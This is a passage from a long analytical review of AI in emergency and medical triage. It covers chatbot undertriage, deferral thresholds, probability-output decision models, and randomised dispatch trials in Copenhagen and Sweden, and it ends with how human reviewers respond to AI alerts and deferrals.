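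A rough calculation suggests that the unexplained part is large, although it assumes that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, which is a crude fit for four vignettes. Under that assumption, a model with an AUC of 0.95 should catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The chatbot caught 48%, which fits an AUC of about 0.81. At that AUC, lowering the threshold until it caught 94% would mean false alarms for about 63% of non-emergencies, far more than the 12% to 28% of the other models.

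GPT-5-mini's default also counts against the explanation, because it leaned towards safety like the other models when Yamin and colleagues queried it directly. If ChatGPT Health had a strong preference against hospital visits, that preference probably came from something OpenAI had added or from the form of the question. Yamin and colleagues couldn't check, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer accessible and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

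Some of the gap between 48% and 94% may come from the form of the question. ChatGPT Health chose from four levels of urgency and usually gave the asthma patients the second highest, "within 24 to 48 hours". Yamin and colleagues offered only "yes" or "no", so a model that would have chosen that middle option had to treat the case as either more urgent or less urgent.

The evidence that the models rank clear emergencies above other cases is also thin, because it compares only four emergency vignettes with 32 others. A second analysis is more informative because it compares 40 emergency vignettes with 38 others, after adding 18 textbook vignettes and counting the borderline cases as emergencies. In this analysis, the models with high reasoning had lower but still good AUCs, from 0.88 to 0.94. The chatbot's results also came closer to what GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict, which supports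 the threshold explanation for borderline patients.

A badly placed threshold therefore probably explains part of the undertriage, but the study doesn't show that it explains most of it. The finding about steering is more reliable because the researchers could query those models directly, and measuring a change in a model's decisions doesn't require correct clinical labels.

### Fewer false alarms in conversation, more misses

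In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of cases to test the difference between choosing a letter and answering in conversation. They combined five public collections, including patients' posts on an online forum, and had emergency physicians label most of the cases, with five physicians per case. On the 527 cases with one clear answer, they compared the letter each of 12 models chose with the urgency its conversational answer conveyed, as judged by another language model.

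Compared with the letter format, conversation reduced overtriage and increased undertriage for every model. The last column of the table shows how many times worse an undertriaged case must be than an overtriaged one for the two formats to do equal harm. If undertriage is worse than overtriage by more than that ratio, the letter is the safer format.

| Model | Overtriage, letter → conversation | Undertriage, letter → conversation | Break-even ratio |
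|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% → 8.0% | 4.2% → 14.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% → 4.9% | 8.5% → 17.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% → 6.8% | 2.5% → 16.5% | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% → 2.5% | 7.1% → 25.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% → 3.6% | 16.5% → 28.6% | 0.2 |

If undertriage is even twice as bad as overtriage, the letter is the better choice for all five models. But half of these cases are emergencies, so conversation would compare better in a test with a realistic base rate. The ratio also gives an error between two mild levels the same weight as a missed emergency.

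When the two formats disagreed, the conversational answer was the less urgent one 91% of the time on average. Linzmayer and colleagues report that in emergencies these answers often start with a mild suggestion, such as calling a doctor, and list the reasons to go to hospital further down. The judge may have given too little weight to those later warnings, as in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. But its labels matched those of human raters about as often as the raters matched each other, and a frightened patient may also miss warnings that come late in the answer.

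*AcuityBench* also includes 217 cases on which the physicians disagreed. When Linzmayer and colleagues ran a model five times on each case, its answers generally varied less than the physicians' opinions. A service that ran a model several times on each case and deferred only when the answers differed would therefore probably fail to hand over many cases that doctors find uncertain.

GPT-5.4 was better at explaining why the physicians had disagreed than at choosing a triage level. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most contested cases rated its description of the uncertainty at least 4 out of 5 in all 20, but agreed with its triage level in only 10. Such descriptions could be useful in the note that accompanies a deferred case.

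### Models that return probabilities directly

Decision models, a newer kind of system, take a description of the case and a list of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that several companies released such models in September and October 2026 and that services increasingly use them in clinical triage. They seem ideal for applying a deferral threshold because they output probabilities directly.

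*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a model called Jev with four general-purpose language models. The test had 135 decision points from 62 cases in which information about the patient arrived in stages. At each point, the model could recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care, or ask for more information.

Jev's probabilities had the smallest average squared error of the five models, but were still poorly calibrated. Its confidence in its preferred option differed from its accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. It recognised 22 of the 26 urgent cases but only 3 of the 37 in which it should have asked for more information. None of the other models recognised more than ten of those 37.

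When the researchers asked Jev separately whether it had enough information, it identified 36 of the 37 cases where it did not, but it also asked for more in 54 of the 98 cases where it did. Even many needless questions may be worthwhile, because each takes the caller a few seconds, while a nurse's review takes minutes. A triage system would need separate thresholds for asking and deferring.

The results also show that a threshold can perform poorly on new cases. You et al. chose thresholds that kept needless requests for information to 10% on one set of cases, but the rate was 15% to 16% on the next set. Chance may explain part of this, as there were only 98 cases. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, reports a similar failure outside medicine, where a threshold chosen for a 5% error rate produced an 8.9% error rate on other data.

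Developers often advertise how many cases a decision model can decide within such an error budget. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Jev answered 69% of exam questions with at least 90% confidence, and 1.7% of those answers were wrong. This is again an overall error rate, so a similar figure for a triage line would not show how many emergencies the model missed.

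### A ratio in the prompt or a threshold outside the model

A service can put its cost ratio in the prompt and let the model decide, or it can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare that with a threshold. Yamin and colleagues consider both acceptable.

The prompt is easier to set up because it needs no labelled cases. It also works in a conversation, and clinicians can read and discuss it. But even a model that follows the prompt perfectly applies the ratio to its own probability estimates, and most of the models in the study were poorly calibrated. Suppose a service sets a ratio of 10, which means a threshold of 9.1%. If the model's estimates at that level are three times too high, it will send people to hospital at a true risk of 3%, as if a miss were about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. If they are three times too low, the true threshold is 27% and the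 effective ratio is less than 3.

A threshold set outside the model, using reviewed local cases, can correct this. With it, the software also treats patients with the same score alike and can record exactly why it released a case. A second threshold lets the system defer cases to a human, whereas Yamin and colleagues tested their prompts only on a choice between two actions.

Setting thresholds this way requires labelled data. Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds on the same cases they used to judge them, so the results show what is possible rather than what a hospital would get with new patients. The cutoffs that failed to carry over to new cases suggest the difference can be substantial. Release thresholds are also far below the range anyone has tested. The most cautious prompt in the study corresponds to a threshold of 1%, compared with 0.33% in the worked example. A model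 that gives most low-risk patients the same round number can't separate them at that level.

The external threshold is better for releasing cases without review, because a service can check the threshold's miss rate before launch and audit it afterwards. A ratio in the prompt is better for advice that a clinician will see anyway, or as a temporary measure until a service has enough labelled cases.

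If a supplier updates the model, an external threshold may no longer match its scores, and a prompt may have a different effect. As an easy first check, a service could run the method that Yamin and colleagues used to recover a ratio on thousands of old cases after every update, since it compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and needs no patient outcomes. This would show whether the model had become more or less cautious in acting on its own estimates, but the service would still need real outcomes to find out whether those estimates had become less accurate.

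## What happened when dispatchers and nurses were given AI warnings?

Even an accurate warning helps patients only if staff act on it, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021 and found only two randomised trials. In the Copenhagen trial, alerts about possible cardiac arrests made no clear difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised. In the Swedish trial, risk scores helped dispatchers choose which of several waiting patients should get the next ambulance, but the improvement was small and only just statistically significant.

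### The Copenhagen model on old recordings

The Copenhagen model, made by the Danish company Corti, transcribes calls and estimates the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, 918 of which were for cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests in a median of 44 seconds, while the dispatchers who had taken the calls recognised 72.5% in a median of 54 seconds. But the model raised false alarms on 2.7% of the other calls, more than twice the dispatchers' 1.2%.

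The table shows how far the two overlapped.

| | Dispatcher recognised the arrest | Dispatcher missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognised it | 655 | 117 |
| Model missed it | 10 | 136 |

If dispatchers had acted on every alert as well as on their own judgement, they would have recognised 782 arrests, or 85%, instead of 72.5%. The researchers ran a trial because of this large potential improvement.

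In the bottom row, dispatchers recognised only 10 of the 146 arrests that the model missed. The reviewer in the worked example misses one emergency in ten, regardless of the model's assessment. These dispatchers missed more than nine in ten of the arrests that the model also missed, so relying on them would have corrected few of this model's errors.

### The randomised trial

From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues tested the model on live calls. The model updated its estimate every second. When the estimate passed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

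The model processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 arrests, and again had a higher sensitivity than the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Yet the alerts made little difference. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups. They gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) in 64.8% of calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without.

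The trial's design left little room for alerts to improve recognition. It included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests among them. Even perfect use of the alerts could therefore have added only 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10, based on the earlier recordings.

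A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better, which rules out a large benefit among flagged arrests but not a smaller, useful one. If the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, the trial would have had only about a two in three chance of detecting the effect.

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not following the alerts. They have some evidence for this, because dispatchers missed 22 arrests with an alert on the screen. At the other group's miss rate, they would have missed about 30, so the alerts may have helped them recognise eight more. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert at once, they would also have recognised the arrests they did catch about 20 seconds sooner. Blomberg and colleagues write that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The tool also gave no reasons for its predictions,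 as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher who disagreed had nothing to check.

### Twenty-eight extra responses for each arrest

Across both groups, dispatchers missed 54 cardiac arrests that the model had flagged. The model also raised 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers had already sent the full cardiac-arrest response to 2,764 of those calls, presumably because many of the patients were seriously ill in some other way. Obeying every alert would have meant sending an extra full response to each of the other 1,519.

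That is about 28 extra responses (1,519 / 54) for each extra arrest recognised. Following every alert is therefore worthwhile only if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending an unneeded full response.

The positive predictive value of 17.8% gives a very different impression, since it means fewer than five false alerts for every true one. But dispatchers had already recognised most of the emergencies that the model correctly flagged. Among the 1,573 alerts that would have changed a dispatcher's decision, only 54, or 3.4%, were real. A dispatcher who always overruled these alerts would have been right 28 times out of 29. These are the alerts that matter when a service decides whether staff must obey a model, and the overall positive predictive value doesn't show how few of them were real.

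The 1,519 extra responses come to about three a day and would have raised the number of emergency dispatches by 2.7%. In return, dispatchers would have recognised one more arrest every nine days, or one for every 28 extra responses. If recognition raised a patient's chance of survival by five percentage points, which is an invented figure, the service would save one life for about every 560 extra responses.

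Treating a missed cardiac arrest as well over 28 times as bad as a false alarm is easy to defend, because the patient needs CPR within minutes. The Tampere service acted as if a miss was only 3 to 22 times as bad, which would make the Copenhagen dispatchers right to ignore the alerts, but that range is for a slower ambulance. Obeying every alert would still do more harm than good if more than one in 28 of the extra responses delayed another patient and did as much harm as a missed arrest. This limit deserves some attention because the full response takes up a physician as well as an ambulance.

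The figure of 28 may also be too high. Based on the sensitivities for all 1,110 arrests, obeying every alert would have found at least 83 more arrests, not 54. The numbers differ probably because Blomberg and colleagues left some groups of calls out of the main analysis, such as those forwarded from the out-of-hours service. With 83 arrests, there would be about 18 responses for each additional arrest found. On the other hand, some patients whose arrest the dispatcher missed probably got an ambulance for another reason. They went without the CPR instructions and the physician, but the miss was still less harmful than releasing the call would have been.

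### A cheaper way to use an alert

The protocol let dispatchers either ignore the alert or send a full emergency response. It could also have let them check again. Blomberg and colleagues had suggested roughly this in their 2019 paper, with the model's alert prompting the dispatcher to pay closer attention to breathing and consciousness.

Fifteen seconds of extra questions on each of the 5,847 calls the model flagged would have taken about 24 hours of call time over the 16 months. If those questions had uncovered only half of the 54 missed arrests, dispatchers would have spent less than an hour for each arrest found. They could send the ambulance while they asked, so the questions need not delay help to patients they were already worried about.

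Asking the same question again would probably not be enough. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had already discussed breathing in 93% of the calls where the model detected an arrest and they did not. Many people in cardiac arrest gasp, and callers often mistake this for breathing. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA-Recognition of OHCA Data Table* (2024), an evidence summary from an international resuscitation committee, reports such gasping in 30% to 60% of arrests. It also describes a protocol under which dispatchers recognised 72% of arrests at first and 81% after they changed how they asked about breathing, began counting breaths and listened for words such as "gurgling". An alert that prompted the dispatcher to count breaths would be worth testing.

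### Was the model better, or just less strict?

The model had a higher sensitivity than the dispatchers, and Blomberg and colleagues conclude that it surpassed human recognition. But anyone can raise their sensitivity by suspecting cardiac arrest more often. A fairer comparison would compare the model and the dispatchers at the same false-alarm rate.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of the model and the dispatchers at the same false-alarm rate, if the scores for cardiac arrests and other calls follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the AUC in the trial period was about 0.99 for the dispatchers and 0.98 for the model. At the dispatchers' false-alarm rate of 0.4% of calls, the model would have caught about 63% of arrests, compared with their 77.5%. For the 2014 recordings, the same calculation gives nearly equal results, 75% for the model and 72.5% for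 the dispatchers.

Bell curves are a crude guide at such low false-alarm rates, so this doesn't prove that the dispatchers ranked calls better than the model. But it makes it doubtful that the model ranked them much better. Most of its extra sensitivity probably came from a lower threshold. Following an alert from such a model means acting on weaker evidence than usual, and a dispatcher has little reason to do that unless the service has explained why it is worth 28 unneeded responses.

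The model's speed is harder to explain this way. On the 2014 recordings, it was 10 seconds faster at the median than the dispatchers, with the same words to go on, although a lower threshold can also speed up a decision.

### Arrests that the model missed

In *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), trained auditors reviewed the model's errors from the same period. The caller had described a completely different condition in 31% of the arrests the model missed and said the patient was breathing normally in 28%. There was a language barrier in 23%.

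These causes need different remedies. A lower threshold might help when a caller mentions collapse but also says that the patient is breathing. It would do little when the caller describes a completely different condition, because the words the model relies on never come up. To catch those calls, the threshold would have to be so low that the model also flagged a large share of ordinary calls. Language barriers are more of a reason to defer. Whenever a language barrier makes the model unreliable, a service could send the call to a dispatcher with an interpreter, whatever the estimated risk, though a slow hand-over would delay help for some patients who need it within minutes.

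The auditors also found that 28% of the false alarms involved patients reported unconscious, and 13% involved people with irreversible signs of death. Counting these the same as a false alarm about a sprained ankle makes the model look worse than it was. Few people would want a dispatcher to ignore an alert about an unconscious patient, even if the patient's heart turned out to be beating.

### The Swedish model and its settings

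About 6,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest outside hospital in Sweden, and 12% survived in 2022, according to *Race against time*, Fredrik Byrsell's 2024 doctoral thesis on dispatch centres. Byrsell and colleagues had earlier tested a model on Swedish calls from 2018. The test used 851 cardiac arrest calls and 85,205 other calls, according to ILCOR's summary.

The model's main benefit was speed. It recognised 36% of arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers, but by the end of the call the gap had nearly closed, at 86% and 84%. The Swedish dispatchers' errors also overlapped less with their model's than in Copenhagen. The model caught 52 arrests that dispatchers missed, and dispatchers caught 38 that the model missed. Together they would have recognised 90%. Dispatchers recognised 31% of the arrests the model missed, compared with 7% in Copenhagen, so the value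 of a human backstop evidently varies a lot between services.

This test used recordings, however. The Copenhagen model was also faster than dispatchers on recordings, but dispatchers who saw its alerts took as long as those who did not.

Byrsell and colleagues ran the model at several false-alarm settings, which made it more or less likely to flag a call as a cardiac arrest, according to M3 India's *Machine learning can support dispatchers* (2021). In the Swedish data, each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate produces about 852 more false alarms, or about one for every arrest.

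The important comparison is between neighbouring threshold settings. In an invented example, at a 1% false-alarm rate the system finds 40 cardiac arrests that dispatchers miss, and at a 2% rate it finds 52.

| Setting | False alarms | Extra arrests found | False alarms per extra arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 852 | 40 | 21 |
| 2% | 1,704 | 52 | 33 |
| Step from 1% to 2% | 852 | 12 | 71 |

A service that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should stay at the 1% setting. The 2% setting averages only 33 false alarms per arrest, but the last 12 arrests it catches add 71 false alarms each. Copenhagen's figure of 28 is also an average over all the alerts. Obeying only the highest-scoring alerts would probably have required fewer responses per arrest, and obeying only the weakest would have required more. A service could therefore require dispatchers to obey strong alerts and let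 them use their judgement on the rest.

### The Swedish ambulance-queue trial

In the second trial, known as MADLAD, dispatchers had an easier decision to make. When an ambulance became free, they had to choose which of two or more waiting patients should get it. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, between February 2021 and December 2024. Together the regions have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours.

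All the patients were adults whom a dispatch nurse had already assigned a low-priority ambulance. The researchers chose them partly for safety, since they were less urgent and would all still get an ambulance. Dispatchers excluded situations where another factor would decide who got an ambulance first, such as one patient being much closer or lying outdoors in the cold.

The risk scores came from a model that used the patient's age and sex, the nurse's answers in the triage software, and words from the free-text notes. An earlier version, described by Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, predicted hospital admission, critical care and death within two days. The version in the trial predicted four outcomes, to which the researchers gave different weights:

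- an abnormal first assessment by the ambulance crew (weight 4)
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
- treatment by the crew, such as oxygen or medication (weight 1)
- hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days (weight 1)

Suppose the model gives one patient probabilities of 20%, 10%, 50% and 40% for these outcomes, and another 10%, 5%, 70% and 60%. Adding the weighted probabilities gives the first patient a score of 1.9 and the second 1.8. The first would get the ambulance, although the second is more likely to be admitted to hospital.

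When a dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button, the computer randomly showed or withheld the model's result. If it showed the result, it marked the highest-scoring patient in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was not. In both groups, the dispatcher made the final choice after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

### What the scores changed

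Spangler and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score, a standard measure of how abnormal a patient's vital signs are. Ties also counted as correct. Over 1,245 situations with 2,764 patients, the results were:

| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the scores | 62.5% |
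| By dispatchers with the scores | 68.3% |
| Always the patient with the highest risk score | 72.2% |

The scores led to one more correct choice in about every 17 situations. This nearly doubled dispatchers' margin over chance, from only 6.8 percentage points to 12.6. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = 0.047).

Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, these dispatchers generally followed the tool's advice. They chose the patient with the highest risk score 54.0% of the time without seeing the scores and 80.9% of the time when they could see them. The tool therefore changed about 27 of every 100 decisions, for a net gain of about six correct decisions. Many of the other changes presumably replaced one patient with another who was about as ill.

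Dispatchers overruled the tool in about 19 of every 100 decisions, and these overrides made the results worse on average, accounting for the drop from 72.2% to 68.3%. This comparison was not planned in advance, and dispatchers may have had good reasons that vital signs don't capture, such as a patient's severe pain. However, the result does not support the idea that staff know when to distrust this tool.

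The confidence colours didn't help them either. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of red suggestions and 80.3% of orange ones, even though the model's choice was correct in 78.5% of the red cases and only 67.4% of the orange ones. Spangler and colleagues also estimated that if the model had decided the red cases and the dispatchers the orange ones, 71.8% of the choices would have been correct, about the same as if the model had decided everything. On these figures, deferring the less certain half of the cases would have used staff time without improving the choices. But the dispatchers had seen the model's suggestions in the orange cases and usually followed them, so the estimate can't show how well they would have done alone.

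Dispatchers also made decisions faster. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, although Spangler and colleagues only decided to analyse this afterwards. The difference of just under two minutes is small compared with a wait of about half an hour, but it may free the dispatcher sooner for the next call.

### How reliable is the Swedish result?

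The result is fragile. The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that one of them could include the trial in a doctoral thesis. Some patients' vital signs were missing, so the researchers estimated them with a statistical method that uses random numbers. They acknowledge that changing those numbers can move the result across the usual threshold for statistical significance.

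Some dispatchers may also have tried to get around the randomisation. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because a dispatcher ran another comparison with the same patients before anyone sent an ambulance. Of these, 200 were in the group without scores, more than chance would explain. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers who saw no score ran the comparison again in the hope of getting one. This is a problem for the trial, but it also suggests that dispatchers found the tool useful. Lee and colleagues rated this trial at high risk of bias and had "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

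Another weakness is how the study judged the choices. The researchers weighted the four outcomes so that the risk score would behave like the National Early Warning Score, then judged the choices by the National Early Warning Score. They argue that vital signs are a fair test because the model was not trained on them directly. That is partly true, but nobody had asked the dispatchers to predict vital signs. The second measure, based on the model's own four outcomes, improved by a similar amount, from 63.0% to 69.6%, but it favours the model even more. Neither measure shows whether patients recovered better because the ambulance came to them first.

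Spangler and colleagues write that the effect could have been substantially larger if dispatchers had followed the tool more closely. They suggest that the difficulty of judging patients over the phone may explain why dispatchers without the scores did only slightly better than chance. They expect a larger effect in services whose call-takers have less medical training than Swedish nurses. This is plausible because there would be more errors to correct, but a less experienced call-taker might also enter poorer information into the triage software, and the model depends on that information.

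### Ranking, threshold or neither

The Swedish tool changed the order in which patients got ambulances but not how many ambulances went out, so nobody had to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed emergency. The only downside of following the tool was a longer wait for the other patients, who were slightly less ill on average. That probably explains part of the difference in how staff responded.

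| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the dispatcher | Is this a cardiac arrest? | Who gets the next ambulance? |
| When the advice appeared | Unasked, during the call | When the dispatcher pressed a button |
| Price of following it | An extra ambulance and physician, if not already sent | A longer wait for another patient |
| Correct without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |

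The Copenhagen alerts were meant to move the dispatchers' threshold, but apparently moved it very little, if at all. Dispatchers recognised arrests no faster, and barely more often. But the trial can't settle the question. Alerts that made dispatchers readier to suspect an arrest would have increased both recognised arrests and unneeded responses, while alerts that improved their ranking would have increased only recognised arrests. Blomberg and colleagues removed the false alerts before comparing the groups, and they report the 1,519 responses for both groups together, so we don't know how many unneeded responses each group had. A future trial should count these separately for each group.

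Higher accuracy can also accompany a threshold change in the other direction, towards less overtriage and more undertriage. Lee and colleagues summarise a test on past calls in which a model was right 60.8% of the time and call-centre specialists 47.6%. The model overtriaged 31.1% of patients, compared with the specialists' 45.7%, but undertriaged 8.1%, compared with their 6.7%. It avoided about ten cases of overtriage for each extra undertriaged patient. A service that considers undertriage more than ten times as bad as overtriage should therefore prefer the specialists, despite their lower accuracy.

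## Does the human who receives the case catch the emergency?

Deferring a case protects the patient only if the reviewer recognises the emergency in time. The worked example assumed that the reviewer misses one emergency in ten, regardless of how monotonous the shift is or how long the queue is. Real reviewers' miss rates vary much more and are hard to measure.

### Nurses on Swedish emergency calls

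Swedish dispatchers need no medical training beyond a 14-week course, but they can ask a nurse for help with a call. The nurse joins by phone or chat and takes responsibility for the call's priority. In *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022) compared calls with and without a nurse in four regions in early 2015. They treated the ambulance crew's assessment at the scene as the correct answer.

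| | Dispatcher alone | With a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a known priority | 22,345 | 1,158 |
| Patients in the most urgent group | 45% | 33% |
| Undertriage, as a share of all calls | 22.9% | 32.0% |
| Most urgent patients who got top priority | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Other patients who got a lower priority | 67.3% | 84.8% |

The most serious errors were also more common in calls with a nurse, where 11% of the most urgent patients got the lowest of the three priorities, compared with 3% in the other calls.

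But dispatchers chose which calls to pass to nurses, without set criteria. They had little reason to ask a nurse about an obvious emergency, which would explain why fewer of the nurses' patients were urgent. The urgent patients who reached a nurse were probably those who sounded harmless. Suppose that dispatchers recognise 60% of obvious emergencies and 20% of obscure ones, and that nurses get only the obscure ones and recognise 30%. The records would then show 60% for dispatchers and 30% for nurses, even though the nurses recognised more of the obscure emergencies than dispatchers would have.

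The nurses also seem to have used a higher threshold. If the urgency of patients follows two bell curves of equal width, the figures in the table imply an AUC of about 0.66 for dispatchers alone and 0.64 with a nurse. At the dispatchers' false-alarm rate, the nurses would have given top priority to about 52% of the most urgent patients, close to the dispatchers' 55%. So most of the gap in sensitivity could come from nurses wanting stronger evidence before sending an ambulance with sirens. Ranking patients nearly as well on harder calls would count in the nurses' favour.

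The study also covers only calls that led to an ambulance, so it leaves out callers whom a nurse advised, rightly or wrongly, to stay at home. The 32% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies that nurses would miss among cases an AI system defers to them.

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* avoided the problem of dispatchers choosing the calls by drawing random samples of recorded calls to two Danish out-of-hours services, which 24 physicians then judged. Nurses who used decision software made clinically relevant undertriage errors in 3.7% of calls, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners. The nurses also overtriaged more often, so the threshold may again explain part of the difference, this time because theirs was lower. How cautious nurses are as reviewers evidently depends on the service.

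### The Washington trial

Assigning callers to the nurse at random is the fairest way to remove the selection problem. Washington, DC did this from April 2018 to March 2019 with callers whom the 911 call taker had already judged low-risk. The Lab @ DC's *911 Nurse Triage Line substantially reduces unnecessary ambulance dispatches* (2022), written by the city's own research team, describes the method as basically a coin flip by the call taker's computer. The call taker could offer a nurse on 3,030 calls, and the other 3,023 got the usual response.

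| | Usual response | Nurse available |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 97% | 56% |
| Ambulance took the patient to hospital | 73% | 45% |
| Emergency department visit for a non-emergency within 24 hours* | 30% | 25% |
| Primary care visit within 24 hours* | 2.5% | 8.2% |

*Only callers with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, who made up 51% of the total.

The nurses clearly reduced ambulance use, although the effects on emergency department and primary care visits had faded after six months. The trial provides much less evidence about missed emergencies. Georgetown's McCourt School, summarising the paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2024, concludes that nurses "can safely connect callers" to suitable care. But neither that summary nor The Lab @ DC's reports how many callers needed an ambulance and didn't get one.

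The ambulance figures can't fill this gap. For every 41 ambulances the programme avoided, there were 28 fewer trips to hospital. The table doesn't show whether those 28 patients never needed a hospital and would have gone only because an ambulance was at the door, or whether the nurses turned away a few who did need one.

The trial was also too small to settle the question. If 0.5% of these callers had true emergencies, the nurse group included about 15 of them, and nurses who missed one in ten would have missed one or two. The Lab @ DC's *Can nurses at the 911 call center improve care?* reports that policymakers had said they would count less ambulance or emergency department use, or more primary care, as a success. Safety was not among these original criteria. The same page reports that by August 2022 the programme had referred more than 20,000 calls to places other than an emergency department.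 Linking those calls to hospital and death records would show far more about missed emergencies than the trial could.

### Rare emergencies and frequent false alarms

A nurse who reviews deferred cases spends most of the shift on people who turn out to be fine. In laboratory experiments, people miss a larger share of targets simply because targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

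In later experiments, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a change of threshold (*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, 2007). People could still tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare, but they were readier to answer "no", so they also raised fewer false alarms.

The same shift would change the thresholds in the worked example. If the reviewer ranked cases as well as before but missed 30% of emergencies instead of 10%, the false-alarm rate would fall from 20% to about 5.5%. The escalation threshold would drop from 6.5% to 2.7%, because the reviewer would miss too many emergencies among the riskiest deferred cases. The release threshold would fall slightly, from 0.33% to 0.22%, because reviews would cause fewer needless ambulance runs.

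Searching a picture is very different from questioning a caller, so the 30% shouldn't be copied into a triage formula. The rarity is realistic, though, since only 46 of the 1,900 deferred cases in the invented system (2.4%) were emergencies.

To study how false alarms affect staff, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one, a pattern usually called alarm fatigue. The study was observational, so nurses with many alarms may have been slower because they were busier, but patients would wait longer in either case.

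Some training helps. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback kept people's thresholds lower when they went back to rare targets. A triage service could have actors make occasional test calls for a similar effect. These calls would also help it measure a reviewer's miss rate, because real deferred cases contain too few emergencies to measure it well.

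### How the message changes the reviewer

Two experiments show that people judge a case differently when they know that an AI system has passed it to them, although the effects differed in direction. Studies that simulate the reviewer assume that this knowledge has no effect.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife camera photographs on which an AI system had deferred, and asked whether an animal was present. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when a message said that the AI had deferred. Averaged over all conditions, adding the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When people saw a wrong guess and no deferral message, they were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

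Bondi and colleagues suspect that the word "deferred" made people expect a hard image and concentrate, but they did not measure how long people looked. Wrong guesses hurt more than right ones helped, because people mostly agreed with the AI already when it was right. The researchers doubt that this pattern would hold for other data or for experts. Half the images contained an animal, so the experiment can't show whether a message counteracts the low-prevalence effect.

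Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a test much closer to triage. They asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. For some conditions the AI gave a score, and for others it displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table shows the decisions on which the AI was usually wrong.

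| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

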